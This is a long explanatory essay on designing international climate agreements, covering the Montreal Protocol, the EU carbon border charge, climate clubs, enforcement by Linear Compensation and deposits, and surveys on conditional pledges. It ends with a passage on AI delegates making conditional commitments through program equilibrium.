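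By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund. Its largest replenishment so far, agreed in 2023, was just under $1 billion, according to SAICM Knowledge, an information service on chemicals policy. The fund approved 286 projects in 2025, worth about $138 million and nearly all in 101 developing countries, according to its *2025* (2025). All 197 eligible states and the EU have joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

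Barrett regards the starting conditions for the Montreal Protocol as unusually favourable. Ozone loss threatened to cause many deaths from skin cancer, replacing CFCs cost relatively little, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* emphasises American self-interest. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, whereas President George W. Bush cited a 95–0 Senate vote when he rejected Kyoto.

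But most of the CFC substitutes were not ready when governments signed. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the treaty increased research and innovation on alternatives. According to a London School of Economics summary of the paper, almost all the science and innovation on CFC substitutes came after Montreal. Lower costs then made it easier for governments to tighten the limits. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, though governments might not have signed if they had expected replacements to be very expensive.

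The bans, the fund and the falling costs all encouraged countries to join, so it is hard to separate their effects. The bans would also be difficult to copy for climate change. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell from a steel beam how much carbon dioxide its maker emitted. A charge based on those emissions raises the same problem that stopped the third step of the Montreal trade rules.

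### The EU's border charge

The EU has nevertheless introduced such a charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), for a few goods: iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It has been fully in force since January 2026, though the payments start small because the EU is only gradually withdrawing its own industry's free emission permits. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, explains that the charge replaces these permits as protection against competitors with lower carbon costs.

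Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the EU's carbon price is €80. Once the EU's border charge applies in full, it comes to €160 per tonne of steel. If the steelmaker's own government introduces a carbon price of €30, the steelmaker pays €60 at home and €100 at the border. Its total payment stays the same, but its government now collects €60 that would otherwise have gone to the EU.

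This gives a government a reason to price the emissions from its exports to the EU, but little reason to price the rest. A clean factory also pays little whether or not its government has a climate policy. Nordhaus expected such charges to attract few members. Coal-fired power stations, for example, were a major source of American emissions, but the United States exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (2025) describes earlier modelling with a similar result, in which border charges reduced the shift of emissions to other countries but did not give those countries enough reason to join.

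India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed the charge unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The dispute resumed at the 2025 climate summit in Belém, where countries called for talks on such trade measures. Shortly before the Antalya conference a year later, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned of a wider trade conflict.

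India has also responded by negotiating. In October 2026, it agreed with the EU to continue technical talks on recognising each other's carbon pricing, according to IANS's *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue* (2026). India is building its own carbon market and has set targets that limit the emissions of 490 industrial units relative to their output. The border charge makes such a market more attractive, but India also has domestic reasons to build one.

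The EU proposes to extend the charge to 417 more products, made from materials such as steel, starting in 2028. On 2 December 2026, Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* reported that China's commerce ministry was asking the public whether the charge breaks international trade rules, which may mean China is preparing a legal challenge. Nordhaus's tariff on all goods would presumably provoke a much stronger response.

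### Clubs without a penalty

In 2021, the German government advocated a club of willing countries with a joint minimum carbon price (Menner, Reichert and Voßwinkel, *Climate Clubs*, 2021). The Climate Club that the G7 founded in December 2022 has neither a common price nor a penalty. Its members compare policies and standards for heavy industry and help developing countries find support for cleaner factories. Many countries have joined, which is unsurprising because membership requires so little of them.

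The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets is newer and includes larger emitters. Brazil, China and the EU announced it at the Belém summit in November 2025 and formally launched it in Florence in May 2026. "Compliance" means that the law requires companies to take part, unlike in voluntary carbon markets. ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, says membership is open to countries with a nationwide emissions trading system or carbon tax. Brazil chairs the coalition for the first two years, although its own market will not start until 2030, as Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world's carbon markets?* points out.

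The members adopted a work plan for 2026 to 2030 at a meeting in Wuhan on 14 September 2026, according to WRI (2026). WRI attended as an observer and called for more developing countries to take part. Indonesia and South Korea joined in Antalya two months later. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported 13 members and 34 observers. Working groups will deal with carbon market design, emissions measurement and the use of offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere.

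None of this commits a member to a particular price, and outsiders pay no penalty. Wikipedia's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* describes a more ambitious plan with a shared, shrinking emissions cap and a joint border charge. The members have agreed to much more limited work, but it could still help them recognise each other's carbon prices at the border, which requires comparable measurements.

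### A price floor with a common border charge

In 2025, a joint Harvard–MIT project on climate policy proposed a coalition whose members would apply a minimum carbon price to heavy industries such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. They would also apply a common border charge to imports of these goods from non-members, based on the emissions from producing them. Poorer members could have a lower minimum price and receive support.

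| | Shared carbon price | Cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's club (proposal) | yes, for the whole economy | tariff on all imports |
| Harvard–MIT coalition (proposal) | minimum price for heavy industry | charge on emissions from these goods |
| EU border charge | no, the EU applies its own price | charge on emissions from certain goods |
| G7 Climate Club | no | none |
| Open Coalition | no | none |

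A coalition's border charge can cover more of an outside country's exports than a charge by the EU alone. In an invented example, a country produces 100 million tonnes of steel a year and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. It sells 5 million tonnes to the EU and another 15 million to other possible members. If the carbon price is $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide everywhere and exporters bear the full charge, they would pay $500 million a year if only the EU imposed it and $2 billion if all the possible members did.

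A border charge applied only by the EU covers 5 per cent of the country's steel emissions and costs its exporters $0.5 billion a year. If all the possible members apply the charge, it covers 20 per cent and costs them $2 billion. If the country joins, its own carbon price covers all its steel emissions. Its producers then pay up to $10 billion, but to their own government, which can return the money to them or to taxpayers. The real cost to the country is what it spends on reducing emissions. If it can cut a tenth of its steel emissions, or 20 million tonnes, at an average of $25 a tonne, this cost is $0.5 billion. By joining, the country would therefore break even if the EU acted alone, and gain about $1.5 billion if all the possible members applied the charge.

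The gain may be smaller in practice. An outsider could send its cleanest steel to members and sell the rest elsewhere, or price only the emissions from its exports. A charge on a few goods also puts less pressure on outsiders than Nordhaus's tariff, and it leaves out most emissions from cars, homes and farms. But members can more easily defend the charge as equal treatment, because their own producers pay for their emissions too.

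Such a coalition would need China, which makes about half the world's steel. China co-chairs the Open Coalition and already has a national carbon market, but in Antalya it opposed comparisons between national climate plans. It would have to accept much closer comparisons if other countries checked its carbon price at their borders.

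## Responding when a party breaks its promise

Trade penalties put pressure on countries that stay outside an agreement, but a country that has joined can also do less than it promised. A trigger based on promises rather than results does not prevent this. In the earlier example with four national laws, country D's offer to cut 8 GtC helps to trigger the other countries' obligations. If D then cuts only 3, the worldwide total is 29, short of the 30 that B and C required, but they have already made their cuts. Developed countries publish their official emission figures with a delay of more than a year, so the others may not know about the shortfall for some time. The agreement therefore needs a rule for what happens after a shortfall.

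The simplest rule is that if one party breaks its promise, all the others stop keeping theirs. This gives a breach severe consequences, but a cold winter could push one country slightly over its limit and end the whole agreement. The threat is also hard to believe. Once a party has fallen short, everyone, including the parties meant to punish it, would do better to overlook the breach and carry on. A party that expects this can break its promise and then ask for forgiveness.

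### Shifting the burden to the party that fell short

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed a rule that they call Linear Compensation. The total that the parties owe stays the same, but a party that falls short owes more of it in the next period:

```
next obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)
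```

A party's shortfall is the amount by which it missed its latest obligation. Doing more than required earns no credit.

Suppose villages A, B and C share an irrigation canal that needs 30 days of work a year. A village loses 1 for each day it works, and all three villages gain 0.6 each. Work beyond 30 days brings no gain. Without an agreement, no village would work, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.6 for each day it worked. The villages agree on 10 days each and a factor of 1.5. In the first year, B works only 6 days.

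| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | | | | |
| Days owed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Days worked | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Net gain | 5.6 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| **Year 2** | | | | |
| Days owed and worked | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| Net gain | 10 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| **Year 3** | | | | |
| Days owed and worked | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Net gain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

B's shortfall is 4 days and the average shortfall is 1⅓, so in the second year B owes 4 extra days and each of the others owes 2 fewer. B gains 1.6 by falling short but loses 4 a year later, so it benefits from the breach only if it values a gain next year at less than 40 per cent of the same gain now.

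B could also refuse to do the extra days. If it works 10 days in the second year, it is 4 days short again and owes 14 again in the third year, while A and C continue to work only 8. B's net gain is then 5.6 a year instead of 8 for as long as this lasts. If B keeps working only 6 days, the others do less every year, and B's net gain falls from 9.6 to 7.2, 4.8, 2.4 and, in the fifth year, 0. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou prove that under their assumptions no party or group of parties can gain from any series of shortfalls if the factor is large enough.

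The villages have no reason to renegotiate in the second year. They still do 30 days of work and share the highest possible total gain, so any other plan would harm at least one of them. B would like to return to 10 days, but A and C would then get 8 instead of 10. If everyone had stopped working instead, all three would get nothing, so they would all gain from forgiving B.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, a country that fell short owed 1.3 times its shortfall in the next period, on top of its new target, and the other countries' obligations did not change. In the canal example, B would owe 15.2 days and the villages would work 35.2 days in total, although work beyond 30 days is useless. A and C would gain nothing from the extra work, so they would have little reason to insist on it. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou also note that a country that never meets its obligations escapes the penalty.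 They suggest changing the rule so that the total stays constant.

Linear Compensation also copes well with mistakes. If B had accidentally worked a tenth of a day too little, it would have owed a tenth of a day more in the following year, and the matter would have ended there. But the proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Agreed targets.** The parties know the best total and have already divided it among themselves. The rule helps them keep to the division but not to negotiate it.
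- **Visible results.** Everyone can see what each party did in each period.
- **Equal costs at the margin.** One more unit costs every party the same. An international permit market could bring this about for emissions, because countries where cuts are expensive would buy permits from countries where they are cheap.
- **No limit on the response.** The others can always reduce their contributions further. In the example, A and C would reach zero days in the sixth year if B kept working 6. If contributions have a floor, it depends on the costs, the benefits and the parties' patience whether the rule still deters large shortfalls.
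- **No final period.** The parties never reach a last round in which a breach would go unanswered.

Heitzig's later team thought that a similar response could support the national laws described earlier if countries' offers rose smoothly instead of in steps, but they did not test this because they assumed full compliance in their simulations. The rule might also be hard to defend in public. If a large emitter fell short and refused to make up for it, governments that had campaigned for climate action would have to cut less, adding to the extra emissions from the original shortfall.

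### Deposits

Each member can pay a deposit to a neutral body and get it back only if it keeps its promise. This penalizes cheating without requiring the injured parties to do less. In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and that countries must believe somebody will impose it. A deposit makes this easier to believe because the party has already handed over the money. In the two-party game from the first section, a party that promised an effort of 0.6 gains 0.027 by going back to 0.3 once the other has done its part. A deposit slightly larger than 0.027 would make this unprofitable.

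Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in a laboratory. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. If too few joined, the organisers returned all deposits at once and the players played an ordinary public goods game.

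When the agreement required everyone to join, groups using deposits achieved nearly the highest possible payoff. When it required only some players to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive, probably because they give only members a reason to keep their promises. An outsider pays nothing, and can be more confident of benefiting from the members' contributions when deposits back them. Deposits therefore seem to work best when the agreement requires everyone to join.

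In a later study, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) tested deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable. They found that the agreements could still increase contributions and remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the shared good was worth. They think paying a deposit helps players coordinate. This is encouraging for governments that would refuse to put up a large sum, although student players may feel more bound by a small deposit than a finance ministry would.

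Who pays for enforcement also matters. In an earlier experiment, McEvoy (2008) found that players provided less of the shared good when members could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves, partly because many members cheated and partly because an agreement needed more members to be worthwhile. In the game with four parties, for example, three members together gain 1.2 from a contribution that costs 1. If enforcement costs another 0.3, the agreement is worthwhile only if all four join. Contributions rose significantly when McEvoy required everyone to join.

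Deposits can also help when an agreement has a fixed end date. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so a self-interested party will defect then. The others foresee this and have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that parties can avoid this by voluntarily paying small deposits during the game and getting them back at the end. In the simplest two-player case, the total deposit must be at least what a party could gain by defecting in the last round, however long the game lasts.

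When deposits earn no interest, the cheapest plan collects them late. But if the main danger is that a party will leave early, the agreement should collect more of the money at the start. Salizzoni and colleagues also show that some of the remaining parties can continue to cooperate after a breach, but this requires larger deposits because the party that broke its promise still benefits from the others' cooperation.

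An intermediary has to observe what the parties do, hold the money and follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues concede that this moves the commitment problem to the intermediary instead of removing it. They suggest that countries could deposit government bonds. A country's own bonds would be weak security, since a government that has just broken one promise might also refuse to pay its debt. Ecuador's promise to refund its donors if it drilled for oil had the same weakness. Cash or bonds issued by other governments would be safer.

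### What became of the Copenhagen targets

The pledges countries filed after the Copenhagen summit had no deposits or penalties behind them. *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (2024), a study led by Jing Meng of University College London, assesses how well 34 countries had met their pledges by 2020. It counted carbon dioxide emissions both in the country where they occurred and in the country that consumed the resulting goods. The university's summary, *Most countries are struggling to meet climate pledges from 2009* (2024), lists the results.

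| Result | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 15 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Met it only for emissions within their borders | 7 | Belgium, Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland |
| Missed it | 12 | Australia, Austria, Canada, Cyprus, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Switzerland |

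The seven countries in the middle row cut emissions at home partly by importing goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. If another country had made its offer conditional on their cuts, it would have mattered a great deal whether the condition covered only domestic emissions or also counted those from imported goods.

These results are weaker evidence of whether governments keep their promises than they seem. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania met their targets largely because they had moved away from outdated industry. The United States met its target even though Congress never passed the law it depended on, probably because the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020. Japan missed its 25 per cent target but did not strictly break its promise, because the target depended on a global framework that never came about.

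EU members had also filed one joint pledge, which allowed some to do less if others did more. By 2020 their combined emissions were more than 30 per cent below 1990 levels, again partly because of the pandemic, so the EU reached the higher target that it had never formally adopted. Of the six countries in the study that have never belonged to the EU, only the United States met its target.

### Leaving Kyoto and Paris

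Canada promised under the Kyoto Protocol to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below 1990 levels. By 2011 its emissions were well above the 1990 level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice of withdrawal that December and left a year later, about two weeks before the period ended. It therefore never faced the rule that would have deducted 1.3 times its excess emissions from its allowance for the next period. If Kent's estimate was right, a deposit forfeited on withdrawal would have had to be close to C$14 billion to make staying worthwhile on financial grounds alone.

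The Paris Agreement is even easier to leave. A country can now withdraw with one year's notice, and the agreement's compliance committee is not allowed to punish anyone. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden, but Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

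If governments matched each other's efforts, the American exits from the Paris Agreement should have led others to do less. No other country left after the United States first announced its withdrawal. In September 2020, weeks before the exit took effect, China announced that it aimed to become carbon neutral by 2060. Japan and South Korea set similar goals for 2050 in October, and in December EU leaders raised their 2030 target from a 40 to a 55 per cent cut in emissions. However, these governments may have expected the United States to return, and goals for 2050 or 2060 require little of today's ministers.

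The second exit is harder to judge. Most countries still filed new climate plans. The UN climate secretariat's estimate for 2035 dropped sharply, but this partly reflects the missing American target, so it does not show that other countries retaliated.

Most of the plans also promise little more than governments are already doing. In the two-party game, a party that makes an effort of 0.3 out of self-interest does best to stay at 0.3 after the other leaves. Likewise, countries that never did more than suited them have no extra effort to withdraw. The exits are therefore some evidence against a chain reaction, but a weak test of whether states reciprocate. After the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, the remaining parties also went ahead, though they gave Russia more credit for its forests to keep its support.

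### Who can bind a state

| | What it can do | How a government can escape |
|---|---|---|
| National law | oblige ministers to act | parliament repeals the law |
| Courts | order the government to comply | the law leaves the decision to ministers, or parliament changes it |
| Deposit with a neutral body | keep the money | the government accepts the loss |
| Treaty partners | do less themselves or restrict trade | the country leaves, or the partners fail to respond |

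Heitzig and colleagues expect that in many countries citizens or campaign groups could go to court if a government ignored its own conditional climate law. A similar lawsuit failed in Canada. In 2007, opposition parties passed a law that required the government to plan how it would meet its Kyoto target. Friends of the Earth sued when the plan fell short, but in 2008 the Federal Court held that this was a matter for parliament, not judges. By 2012 the governing party had a majority, and parliament repealed the law.

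Dutch courts went further and ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The environmental group Urgenda brought the case, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic. It still appears among the twelve countries that missed their Copenhagen targets, because that study counted only carbon dioxide.

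The Dutch judges based the order on human rights and did not accept that the country could do less because others also emit. Under a conditional law, a court would also have to decide whether foreign governments had done enough to trigger the obligation. Judges would probably be reluctant to decide this unless the law specified a figure and a source for it.

A new government cannot get a deposit back by repealing a law. A deposit also works without any response from treaty partners, who may prefer to overlook an ally's breach. But a government must first agree to pay it, and one that doubts its successors will keep the promise has good reason to refuse.

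## Winning public support for a conditional pledge

A government that wants to make a legally binding pledge needs a majority at home. Attaching conditions should help it win one, because ministers can assure voters that the country won't have to fulfil the pledge if other countries fail to act. This assumes that voters and governments care what other countries do. Some political scientists doubt that they do, and if they are right, conditions solve a smaller problem than the theory suggests.

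### Is free riding the main obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and found little evidence that free riding shapes climate policy. They take the theory to predict that governments will respond in kind to each other's efforts and will do little without a treaty that restrains free riders, and they found that the record of climate policy supports neither prediction. In their view, conflict within countries explains more, because policy depends on whether coal and oil companies, which lose from it, are stronger than the groups that gain.

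Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding make neither prediction. In the two-party game from the first section, for example, a self-interested party makes an effort of 0.3 whatever the other does, so it neither reciprocates nor stays inactive. Free riding only keeps its effort from reaching 0.6, so the theory predicts weak but steady action. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintain that the evidence is still missing.

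The two explanations are compatible. If lobbies make both governments count the cost of their own effort double, each chooses an effort of 0.15. Efforts would rise to 0.3 if the lobbies lost their influence, or if the lobbies kept it but the governments made the conditional agreement that suited them best. With both the agreement and no lobby influence, efforts would rise to 0.6. Conditions are therefore still useful where lobbies are strong, but each government sees only half as much gain in the agreement (0.0135 instead of 0.027). Conditions would be useless if governments gave no weight to foreign emission cuts and acted only for jobs or cleaner air.

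Data on what governments do have not settled the dispute. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate actions tend to rise together. He attributes this pattern, which resembles reciprocity, to countries learning from others' successful policies that a green transition is worth more than they thought.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, 2023) proposes measuring how many tonnes of cuts other countries pledge for each tonne the United States pledges. An earlier calculation, Rhodium Group's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*, put this ratio at between 6.1 and 6.8. But the rest of the world emits roughly seven times as much as the United States, so the ratio would be about as high if every country had independently pledged to cut a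 similar percentage.

### Do citizens reciprocate?

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) draws on surveys from 26 countries and an original survey of Americans. The table's last column gives the share of people whose answer did not depend on what other countries did.

| People surveyed | Question, in short | Unconditional answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 12 European countries, 2009 | Should we do as much as we can even if others do less, or only as much as others do? | 79% |
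| 16 countries, before the Copenhagen summit | Should our country limit emissions if the others reach an agreement? Would it have a responsibility to act if they do not? | 90% (86% for action, 4% against) |
| Americans in nine surveys, 2002–2013 | Should the US cut emissions regardless of others, only if certain other countries do, or not at all? | 87% (80% for cuts, 7% against) |
| 708 Americans recruited online | What should the US do in each of five cases, from a large rise to a large fall in others' use of fossil fuels? | 55% |

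In the last survey, Tingley and Tomz scored Americans' answers from −100 (the United States should burn much more fossil fuel) to 100 (much less). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they cut their use a little and above 70 if they cut it a lot. The average did not fall if others burned more. A few respondents wanted the United States to do less in that case, but about as many wanted it to do more to make up for the damage. The sample leaned towards Democrats, though the pattern was similar among Republicans.

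This is a problem for agreements that rely on retaliation in kind. Tingley and Tomz also described a country that said it would burn less fossil fuel but then burned much more. Half of the respondents instead read that the country had promised this in a treaty. Each respondent could choose several responses.

| The United States should | No treaty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Burn more fossil fuel itself | 3% | 2% |
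| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% |

Public support would therefore be hard to win for Linear Compensation, the rule from the previous section under which the other parties do less after a breach. Trade penalties look easier to win support for, especially against a country that has signed a treaty. However, the question left out what cutting off trade would cost Americans.

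### Three experiments in ten countries

None of these surveys asked about conditional pledges. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger asked about them for their paper *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023). In October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate summit, they surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each of ten countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

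**Pledges by a foreign country.** Respondents read that, according to scientists, countries need to cut emissions by 30 per cent on average by 2030. They chose a target for their own country, later read about a foreign country's pledge, and chose again. The researchers set the foreign pledge relative to each person's first answer. The table shows the five versions for someone who first answered 40 per cent. It leaves out Germany, where a coding error spoiled the experiment.

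| Foreign cut whatever others do | Further cut if others agree to the same | Effect on the target people wanted at home |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | lower |
| 30% | 10% | lower |
| 40% | none | (basis for comparison) |
| 40% | 10% | no increase |
| 50% | none | slightly higher |

Only the larger unconditional pledge made people want more from their own country, and the effect was small. Seeing the foreign country as similar to their own made no consistent difference. The less ambitious pledges lowered the targets people wanted, whereas Tingley and Tomz found no such drop. This may be because respondents in this study saw a specific percentage and moved their own answer towards it.

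**Requests for finance.** In the second experiment, respondents chose which of two hypothetical developing countries should have priority for climate aid. Each country offered an unconditional emissions cut of between 0 and 50 per cent, and some offered a further 10 percentage points in return for support. For the same total cut, respondents generally preferred a country that promised all of it unconditionally. Making the last 10 points conditional helped only when the unconditional part was large, and few poorer countries make large unconditional pledges. The experiment did not test whether people would pay more in total.

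Respondents then chose between pledges for their own government. When the total cut was small, they liked a pledge less if the last 10 percentage points of the cut depended on other countries. When the cut was large, this condition raised support by around 5 percentage points. The effect turned positive at a cut of roughly 30 per cent, the level respondents had read was necessary. People in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, whose governments make conditional pledges, showed the same pattern.

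Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters at home, who seem willing to do their share but do not want to make up for others. Conditions might also confuse people. In a test question, a country promised a cut of 20 per cent, and another 10 points if others acted, which they did not. Asked whether the country would cut 20 or 30 per cent, 68 per cent of respondents answered correctly. If those who did not understand guessed at random, about 36 per cent understood. The main results also held among those who answered correctly.

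### Why the surveys disagree

Other survey experiments seem to contradict each other. Aklin and colleagues report that Bernauer's studies with Gampfer in 2015 and Beiser-McGrath in 2019 found that other countries' actions had very little effect on support for climate policy. Tvinnereim and two colleagues found that reciprocity mattered to Scandinavians but hardly to North Americans. Stroik and colleagues found conditional cooperators among American adults, but almost none among students or Chinese respondents. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found in 2022 that people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted reciprocity, mainly because they thought it fair.

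Question wording explains much of this. A voter might want a 40 per cent cut whatever happens and 50 per cent if others join. If a survey asks whether her country should act even if others don't, she says yes and is counted as unconditional. If it asks how much her country should do in each of several cases, her answers vary and she is counted as a conditional cooperator. If it offers a choice between a treaty with many members and one with few, she prefers the larger one, although she would still act alone. Americans gave unconditional answers 87 per cent of the time to the first kind of question and 55 per cent to the second. Part of that difference may come from the samples, and the second kind used five questions, which gave people more chances to vary their answers.

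Support also depends on how much action the question asks for. In Turkey, 61 per cent wanted to do "as much as" possible even if others did less, but 87 per cent favoured action in the survey that asked about a responsibility to take steps. Steps can be small, and the word "responsibility" may have prompted people to agree. In the United States the two figures were almost the same (76 and 73 per cent), so wording does not affect all countries equally.

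Expressing support in the survey also cost respondents nothing. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people supported action because they thought it was free, and found that those who expected higher energy prices were at least as supportive of unconditional action as the rest. That is reassuring, but their support might still fall once they had to pay the higher bills.

Even accurate surveys would not show what governments will do. In June 2010, 80 per cent of Americans who had an opinion wanted the country to cut emissions regardless of what others did, yet Congress did not pass the law that the American pledge at Copenhagen depended on. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may block action, or that leaders may hold back to win concessions abroad. Those who follow the negotiations most closely, such as the finance and industry ministries that resisted a deeper EU cut, may also respond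 to conditions quite differently from the public.

### When leaders expect voters to read their pledges

Respondents in these experiments could take a pledge at face value, whereas real voters have to ask why a leader made it. Melnick (2025), in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, models a leader who faces re-election. "Honest" leaders weigh the costs of climate policy as the typical voter does. "Captured" leaders also serve an industry lobby, so effort costs them more. Voters do not know which kind they have, and they see the results of a leader's effort only roughly. Leaving out what other countries do, the leader chooses an effort to maximise

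```
effort − ½ × cost × effort² + value of office × chance of re-election
```

Suppose the cost is 0.5 for an honest leader and 1 for a captured one, the value of office is 1, and the error in what voters see has a standard deviation of 1. Without an election, the honest leader would choose an effort of 2 and the captured one an effort of 1. With an election, both raise their efforts to look honest, to about 2.64 and 1.32. Voters re-elect a leader if the result they see is above 1.98, halfway between those two efforts. Honest leaders win re-election about 75 per cent of the time and captured ones about 25 per cent.

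Now each leader can first make a high or a low pledge, with no direct effect on the leader's own payoff. If honest leaders made high pledges more often, voters would judge anyone with a high pledge more leniently, so captured leaders would make high pledges too. If captured leaders made them more often, voters would be suspicious of a high pledge. In equilibrium, both kinds make high pledges equally often. Voters therefore learn nothing about a leader from the pledge, however accurately it is published, and efforts stay at 2.64 and 1.32.

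This result depends on leaders risking nothing when they make a pledge. If voters punish a broken promise for its own sake, as some research cited by Aklin and colleagues suggests, a captured leader takes a risk by pledging a lot. Melnick does not model conditional pledges, but they may be especially attractive to captured leaders, who can promise a lot on a condition that will probably not be met, and so avoid breaking their word.

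Voters would learn more from a binding unconditional pledge. With the same numbers, an honest leader would lose nothing by committing to an effort of 2, the level she prefers anyway. A captured leader would lose 0.5 compared with an effort of 1, and would commit only if the better chance of re-election were worth more than that.

### How much to promise unconditionally

Voters at home and abroad prefer a large unconditional base, but a large base weakens other countries' incentive to match the pledge. For example, party 1 in the two-party game might promise an effort of 0.6 if party 2 does the same, and a smaller base effort whatever party 2 does.

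| Party 1's unconditional effort | Party 2's gain from meeting the condition |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 0.40 | 0.009 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.009 |

Party 1 can promise almost 0.45 unconditionally, about three quarters of its full offer, before party 2 does better by refusing. If party 1 promised 0.4 unconditionally and party 2 refused, party 1 would lose only 0.003. The exact limit depends on the invented payoffs, but a designer can do the same calculation for a real agreement.

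A government could sensibly start by promising unconditionally what voters regard as their country's fair share, and making only the part above it conditional. The 30 per cent in the experiments should not serve as a general rule, because respondents had just read that this was the necessary cut. The experiments also tested only a conditional step of 10 points, so they don't show whether voters would accept an unconditional 30 per cent plus a conditional 30 points.

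A government should write the condition for those who can meet it, the foreign ministries and parliaments that need an exact trigger and a credible promise. Foreign voters are more likely to respond to the unconditional part, so a country seeking finance should present what it will do anyway before what it would do with help. At home, ministers can present the condition as protection against an unfair burden, provided they state plainly how much the country will do in any case and how much it will do if the others join.

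## Designing conditional commitments for AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts for a person, a firm or a government, called its principal. Delegates could avoid some of the trouble that ministers have with conditional pledges. They can exchange machine-readable offers, calculate in milliseconds what each party owes, and leave deposits with a program that pays out by a fixed rule. They can also show each other the code that determines their actions.

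Principals won't always want to reveal their delegate's program. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, whom Filan (2026) interviewed in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, expects trading firms to keep their programs secret because traders gain at each other's expense. A charity, however, could publish the program that divides its donations. Parties to a commons agreement are often more like the charity, since each wants the others to know that it will respond to what they do.

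### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which players hand in programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the others before it acts. In the two-party game from the first section, both parties could hand in this one:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: make an effort of 0.6
otherwise: make an effort of 0.3
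```

Each party then makes an effort of 0.6 and gets 0.748. If party 2 submits any other program, party 1's program sets its effort at 0.3, and party 2 gets at most 0.721. Neither party gains by replacing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and the parties need no later rounds for retaliation.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support a very wide range of outcomes. The players must be able to reach the outcome by choosing their actions independently, and each must get at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Many of these outcomes are unfair. Oesterheld describes a game in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. One player could use a program that gives only 60 per cent of the time, and only if the other player's program always gives. The first player would then get $3.40 on average and the second $1.80.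 The second would accept this because it would otherwise get $1.

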